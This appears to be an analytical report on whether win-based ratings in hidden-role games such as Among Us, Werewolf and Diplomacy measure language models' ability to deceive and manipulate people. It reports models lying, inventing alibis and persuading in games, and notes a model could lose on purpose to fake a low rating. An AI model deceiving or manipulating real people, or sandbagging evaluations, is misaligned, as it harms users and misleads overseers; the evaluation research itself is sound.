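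In Werewolf, players do little except talk and vote, and manipulation can decide a game. Foaster describes a game in which the real Seer announced on the first day that the newly elected mayor, played by Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, was a wolf. The mayor hardly disputed the claim but called the accusation rushed and divisive, and the village voted out the Seer.

In Among Us, Impostors also move around a map, kill crewmates and hide, and they can win by running out the clock. The Deception Elo comes from 2,054 of these games, each with two Impostors and five crewmates drawn from 18 models. It is an ordinary Elo rating with K = 32, except that it compares each Impostor's rating with the crewmates' average rating. If everyone is rated 1500, a win earns each Impostor 16 points.

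Both Impostors earn those points if one of them talks the crew into ejecting an innocent player while the other hides. They also earn them if neither speaks and the game reaches its step limit. The formula has no term for the partner, either side's advantage, or anything said in a meeting.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that reasoning models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher ratings as Impostors than other models did, while smaller models were about as good as the leading ones at detection. They concluded that progress at the frontier improves deception more than it improves detection. But the ratings would look the same if reasoning models were just better at planning routes and choosing when to kill, which they may be. In a separate set of 400 games, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini score what the agents wrote, and found that crewmates almost never lied while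 Impostors often did. Impostors do deceive, then, but the scores don't show that they win by deceiving.

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tested that link with AmongUs-X, a version of the game in which every player states, before and after each meeting, how likely each of the others is to be an Impostor. An Impostor's "deceptive efficacy" is the average drop in the crewmates' suspicion:

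deceptive efficacy = average of (suspicion before the meeting − suspicion after it)

If the crewmates' average suspicion of an Impostor falls from 40% to 25%, the Impostor scores 0.15. Mirakhor then correlated these scores with ratings from 6,798 games in which 20 models played one another:

| Rating system | Crewmate rating and detection | Impostor rating and deceptive efficacy | Impostor rating and killing while surviving |
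|---|---|---|---|
| Elo-style win rate | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Changing the rating formula doesn't help, because all three systems use only wins and losses. In another 1,920 games, copies of one model played both sides. For all 21 models tested, suspicion of the average Impostor rose during a meeting, by 0.5 to 16.7 percentage points depending on the model. Impostors still won about a quarter of these games.

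The evidence is too weak to support Mirakhor's conclusion that no rating based only on wins and losses can measure deception by Impostors. With only 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.60, so a fairly strong link is still possible.

The deception score also doesn't account for how suspicion would have changed without the lies. Meetings often start because somebody has found a body, and the crewmates then pool what they saw, so suspicion of an Impostor would tend to rise even if it lied well. Suppose the evidence alone would have raised suspicion from 30% to 80%, but the Impostor's lies kept it to 40%. The Impostor would still score −0.10, even though its lies worked.

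The harness also helps Impostors lie. It gives them a prepared alibi and a menu of three kinds of lie, and it rejects statements that would give them away. A deceptive alibi appeared in 54.6% of what Impostors said with this check and 17.8% without it. Such help probably reduces the differences in how the models lie, which would weaken any correlation between their lying and their ratings.

The correlation of 0.81 for crewmates is more encouraging. It suggests that a model's rating on the majority side can give some indication of how well it spots hidden enemies, at least when the enemies are also models.

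*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* covers 1,100 Among Us games played by Llama 3.2. Google's Gemini classified about 91% of the deceptive statements as vague or evasive and only 2% as outright false. Evasion was more common in games with more ejections, but the number of evasions, falsehoods or omissions in a game did not predict who won. Each extra evasive statement left the odds of winning almost unchanged (odds ratio 1.00).

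Counting lies is a poor way to measure their effect. If Impostors become evasive mainly when others already suspect them, evasions will be common in games they are losing. Lying could then help Impostors and still show no correlation with winning. Llama 3.2 is also weak by current standards, and a better liar might benefit more from lying.

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) moves Among Us into the three-dimensional world of Minecraft, where the players are models that process both images and text. It defines 23 kinds of deception, including inventing an alibi, faking a task, stalking a victim, and killing only when nobody is watching. Behaving like an ordinary crewmate most clearly separated winning models from losing ones. But some of the best Impostors relied more on false statements in meetings, so models could win in more than one way.

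Impostors also had to find their victims. When Ahn and colleagues gave the Impostors a first-person view instead of the full map, the Impostors made no kills in ten games, so a rating from those games would have mostly measured navigation.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define deception broadly enough to include actions, so faking a task counts. The Minecraft results therefore support a link between winning and deceiving, but give much weaker support for a link between winning and persuading. Skill at following someone down a corridor is also of little use to a chatbot that talks to people online.

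### Cicero wins more than it persuades

Cicero, Meta's negotiating Diplomacy agent, shows that skill at winning games with people can differ greatly from skill at persuading them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that Cicero played anonymously in 40 games of an online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

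Cicero's planning module predicts what the other players will probably do, given the board and the conversation so far, and chooses Cicero's moves. Its language model writes messages to fit those moves, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical or strategically poor. The messages therefore describe Cicero's current plans fairly honestly, though those plans may change later.

Cicero's success in the league could have come from good moves, good messages or both. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two effects in 24 new games. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 games. Because it held 59% of the seats, it would have won about 14 games by chance, and 20 or more only about 1% of the time.

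To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation. Cicero's planner already supplied the same information. A program translated the messages into moves, and an attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that had not been in their original plan. People and Cicero made such attempts in about 8% of their messages, with these success rates:

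| Sender | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded about half as often as human players' attempts did, but it still won most of the games. A rating based on wins would rank it above players who were about twice as persuasive per attempt.

The difference per game was smaller, because Cicero wrote nearly twice as many messages per player. The people also knew that a machine was playing and could usually identify it by the end. They suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Yet Cicero seems to have broken fewer commitments than they did. It may have been more persuasive in the league, where nobody had been told that a machine was playing.

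Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Some sent normal messages, some could discuss only moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best kind of message added 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero evidently doesn't need sensible messages to do well against itself. But copies of Cicero were the hardest players to persuade, so messages may matter more against people.

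### Does fooling models carry over to people?

The success rates in the Diplomacy table also bear on whether skill at influencing models carries over to people. People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people, but only slightly more successful when the recipient was Cicero (8.6% against 7.0%). An evaluator who tested persuasion only on copies of Cicero would have missed the larger advantage. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two kinds of recipient falls just short of statistical significance even if every attempt was independent, so it suggests that tests on models can mislead but doesn't establish it.

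In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues cautioned on theoretical grounds that, in games involving cooperation, an agent that learns by playing against itself may settle on habits that people don't share. DORA, the Diplomacy agent trained entirely this way, scored slightly below average against people. Language models start much closer to human habits because they learn from human writing, but they can still exploit weaknesses that only models have.

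A language model can have more trouble deceiving a different model than a copy of itself. Mirakhor compared games against copies with games against other models and found that performance dropped most on the Impostor side. Mirakhor's explanation is that unfamiliar opponents are harder to deceive. People are presumably even less familiar to a model than other models are.

Ratings also depend on how good the victims are at catching liars. He, Zhou and Sap found that in most of the hidden-role games in SOCIALGYM, the collection of 22 social games, the smallest models' votes were not clearly better than random guessing. If villagers vote at random, skilled and clumsy liars do equally well, so games against such villagers barely measure skill at lying.

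People can be poor at spotting lies as well. In the Diplomacy games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, people marked 45 of their messages to other people as lies, and the recipients recognised five. A model that fails to fool alert models might still fool people. A rating against models can thus be too high or too low as a measure of the ability to manipulate people, and a low one isn't proof of safety.

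The missing experiment would rank many models twice in the same game, once by how well they fool other models and once by how well they fool people. Most studies with human players tested only one or two agents. Zhang and colleagues tested five Werewolf designs against people, but five is too few to compare the rankings. With five designs, even a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99.

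### One ability or several?

If manipulation is a single ability, models should rank in much the same order in every game that requires it. That order should also differ from their order on tests unrelated to manipulation, because otherwise the games may just be measuring general intelligence.

Some of the SOCIALGYM results fit a single ability. The ratings of ten models in hidden-role games had a rank correlation of 0.88 with their ratings in two games about alliances, Survivor and Dead Last, where nobody has a hidden role. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.)

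The bluffing games fit less well. Players in these games must also mislead one another, for instance about their dice or cards, yet Gemma 3 4B ranked third of ten and the much larger Gemma 3 27B ranked last. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, came last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, where players bluff and bargain their way past an inspector.

A model's rating can also depend heavily on which side it plays. In The Resistance, a game like Avalon, GPT-5 mini was rated 693 points above Qwen2.5 3B when they played for the majority, but only 26 points above it when they played as Spies, the deceptive role. A 26-point gap means GPT-5 mini should do better only about 54% of the time. A combined rating would show a large difference in skill and hide that the models were almost equal as Spies.

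A hidden-role rating may mostly measure general ability, so calling it a manipulation score could be misleading. He, Zhou and Sap report rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.87 between the rating and two tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe. The correlations with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning were 0.81 and 0.76. With only ten models, such small differences could easily be due to chance.

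Game Arena's results raise the same doubt. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview came first and second in both chess and Werewolf. Chess involves no lying, so their success in both games probably came from something broader than skill at deception. In poker, where bluffing is important, the same two models came eighth and sixth. GPT-5.2 came fourth in chess and first in poker. Across nine of the models that played both games, the rank correlation between chess and poker results is only about 0.12.

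Poker also differs from Werewolf in that the models couldn't talk, and a good bluff depends on bet sizes and probabilities. Poor results at poker therefore show that averaging the three games combines rather different skills, but not that a model would be poor at deceiving people in conversation. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues plan to combine their games into one overall rating based on Bradley–Terry, though they also want to avoid "a single opaque score".

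Studies disagree about whether good deceivers are also good detectors. Ahn and colleagues found that models that did well as Impostors in Minecraft also tended to do well as crewmates, while the Deception Elo study found that the best models stood out much more as Impostors than as crewmates. Mirakhor reports a correlation of −0.62 between detecting Impostors and doing well as one, but each model in those games played against copies of itself. A model that was good at catching Impostors therefore worsened its own results as an Impostor, which makes a negative correlation almost inevitable.

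### Influence outside games

In a typical controlled persuasion experiment, people give their opinion on a question, talk to a model about it, and then give their opinion again. A control group talks about something unrelated. The difference between the two groups' average changes in opinion estimates the model's influence, and the experiment has no winner or loser.

A Diplomacy player has a plan to protect and knows that everyone else wants to win and may be lying, whereas someone asked about an unfamiliar policy in a persuasion experiment may have no reason to resist. Wongkamjan and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which concluded that AI can match people at persuasion, but they found Cicero only half as successful as people. Both results could be right, since the systems, tasks and listeners were different.

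Ordinary persuasion experiments don't measure manipulation alone, because they also reward honest argument. A test of manipulation has to give the model a goal that conflicts with the person's, such as steering them towards a wrong quiz answer that costs them part of their payment. Researchers would need to get participants' informed consent, keep the stakes low and explain the experiment fully afterwards.

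Game ratings may or may not predict influence outside games. A model that can track what eight Werewolf players believe could also track what one customer believes. But skill at inventing an alibi under pressure may be useless in a friendly conversation that lasts for weeks, where patience and flattery could matter more.

Published comparisons don't settle whether one rating can stand for the ability to manipulate people. SOCIALGYM is unusual in checking its ratings against six outside tests, but all six examine what a model knows or how it handles information, and none measures the model's effect on a person. The Deception Elo, AmongUs-X and Game Arena studies base their scores on games between models. Until someone tests the same models both in hidden-role games and on people, a high game rating is a reason to test a model on people but can't replace that test.

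### The case for a single number, and the alternatives

A single rating is easy to read and lets a developer quickly compare this month's model with last month's. The rules of the game determine the score, so a model can't raise it by sounding persuasive to a judge. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also value the rating because it has no ceiling, since opponents in a game improve along with the models. A fixed test can't distinguish between models once they all get full marks.

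The rating may also capture overall play quite well. When He, Zhou and Sap had a language model judge social skill from transcripts, the judge's average scores ranked the ten models almost exactly as the ratings did, with a correlation of 0.98. An evaluator who wants to know which models play social games well could use the ratings without paying for a judge.

However, a model can fake a low rating by losing on purpose, even though a high rating is hard to fake. Ratings also have no upper limit, so they can keep rising after a model's influence over people has nearly reached its maximum. If one model already convinces 95% of people, a model rated 400 points higher can improve on that by at most five percentage points, and its extra rating points might come entirely from fooling other models.

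The smallest change would be to publish several ratings instead of one. Foaster does this in part, with separate wolf and villager ratings, and SOCIALGYM gives ratings for each family of games and for each side. Separate ratings would have shown that GPT-5 mini's strength at The Resistance lay on the majority side. But every rating would still be based on wins.

Evaluators can also measure influence itself, using methods that several of these studies have already tried:

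| What changes | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Foaster records how players intend to vote before and after each message | Asking people this often would interrupt the game |
| Beliefs | Mirakhor asks for suspicions before and after each meeting | Other speakers and new evidence also change beliefs |
| Actions | Wongkamjan and colleagues compare planned moves with final moves | Misses influence that takes several turns |

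Suppose a Werewolf player accuses an innocent villager, and the number of people who intend to vote for that villager rises from one to four. If nothing else happened in between, the accusation caused the increase. The player may still lose the game because of a partner's mistake, but the evaluator has recorded the influence.

Measures taken over a whole meeting are harder to interpret. AmongUs-X calculates each player's social influence from the change in everyone else's voting intentions between the start and end of a meeting. A player who says almost nothing can therefore score nearly as high as the one who persuaded the group. To separate the players' effects, an evaluator could replay the same meeting with and without one player's message, which is feasible when all the players are models. With people, the evaluator could randomly assign each game either a persuasive agent or one told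 to stay neutral.

Honest players change other players' votes too, so an evaluator measuring manipulation also has to record whether the listeners moved away from the truth and whether the speaker knew the truth. This is easier in games than in ordinary conversation, because the researchers know every role and card.

Direct measures can have better construct validity than ratings. In two SOCIALGYM games, He, Zhou and Sap measured how often models kept a secret word or location out of their public statements. This measure correlated at 0.65 to 0.91 with tests of theory of mind and privacy, but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with tests of general knowledge. Winning in hidden-role games did not separate the two groups of tests as clearly. Keeping a secret isn't manipulation, but the result suggests that a narrow measure of behaviour can isolate a skill that a measure of wins combines with others.

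### A study that could settle the matter

A decisive study would give each model five scores: a rating as the deceptive side against other models, a rating in the same role against people, a measure of changed votes in those games, a measure of manipulation outside games, and a measure of general ability. The test outside games should use different people from those who played.

The number of models matters more than it may seem. If the ratings and the outside scores have a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval depends on the number of models as follows:

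| Models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |

Ten models, as in SOCIALGYM, would be too few to answer the question. A reasonable minimum would be thirty models from many companies, because five versions of one model provide less information than five unrelated models.

The study also needs enough people for each model, because noise in either score weakens the correlation. The reliability of a score is the share of the variance between models that reflects real differences. Then, approximately,

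observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outside score)

Suppose the change in people's opinions has a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, and the models' true average effects have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 100 people per model, each average has a standard error of 2 points, so its reliability is 3²/(3² + 2²), or 0.69. With 400 people per model, it is 0.90. If the rating also has a reliability of 0.90, a true correlation of 0.7 between the rating and the models' effects would appear as 0.55 with the smaller groups and 0.63 with the larger ones. Testing thirty models with 400 people each would take 12,000 people, plus a control group, though each person might be needed for only 15 minutes.

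Even a high correlation would not be enough, because stronger models may be better at everything. The evaluator has to ask whether the rating still predicts manipulation among models of equal general ability. The partial correlation answers this:

r(rating, manipulation given ability) = (r_RM − r_RA × r_MA) / √((1 − r_RA²)(1 − r_MA²))

Suppose the game rating has a correlation of 0.6 with manipulation outside games and 0.8 with general ability, and manipulation has a correlation of 0.7 with ability. The partial correlation between the rating and manipulation, controlling for ability, is (0.6 − 0.56)/√(0.36 × 0.51), or about 0.09. The rating would look like a useful predictor of manipulation, but a general knowledge test would predict it slightly better and cost far less.

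If the partial correlation were 0.5 or more instead, and the rating also predicted the results of models released after the study, evaluators would have good reason to use it as a measure of manipulation. They should write down their predictions for those models before testing any people. If changed votes predict manipulation outside games but wins do not, evaluators can report changed votes instead, since the same games can supply both.
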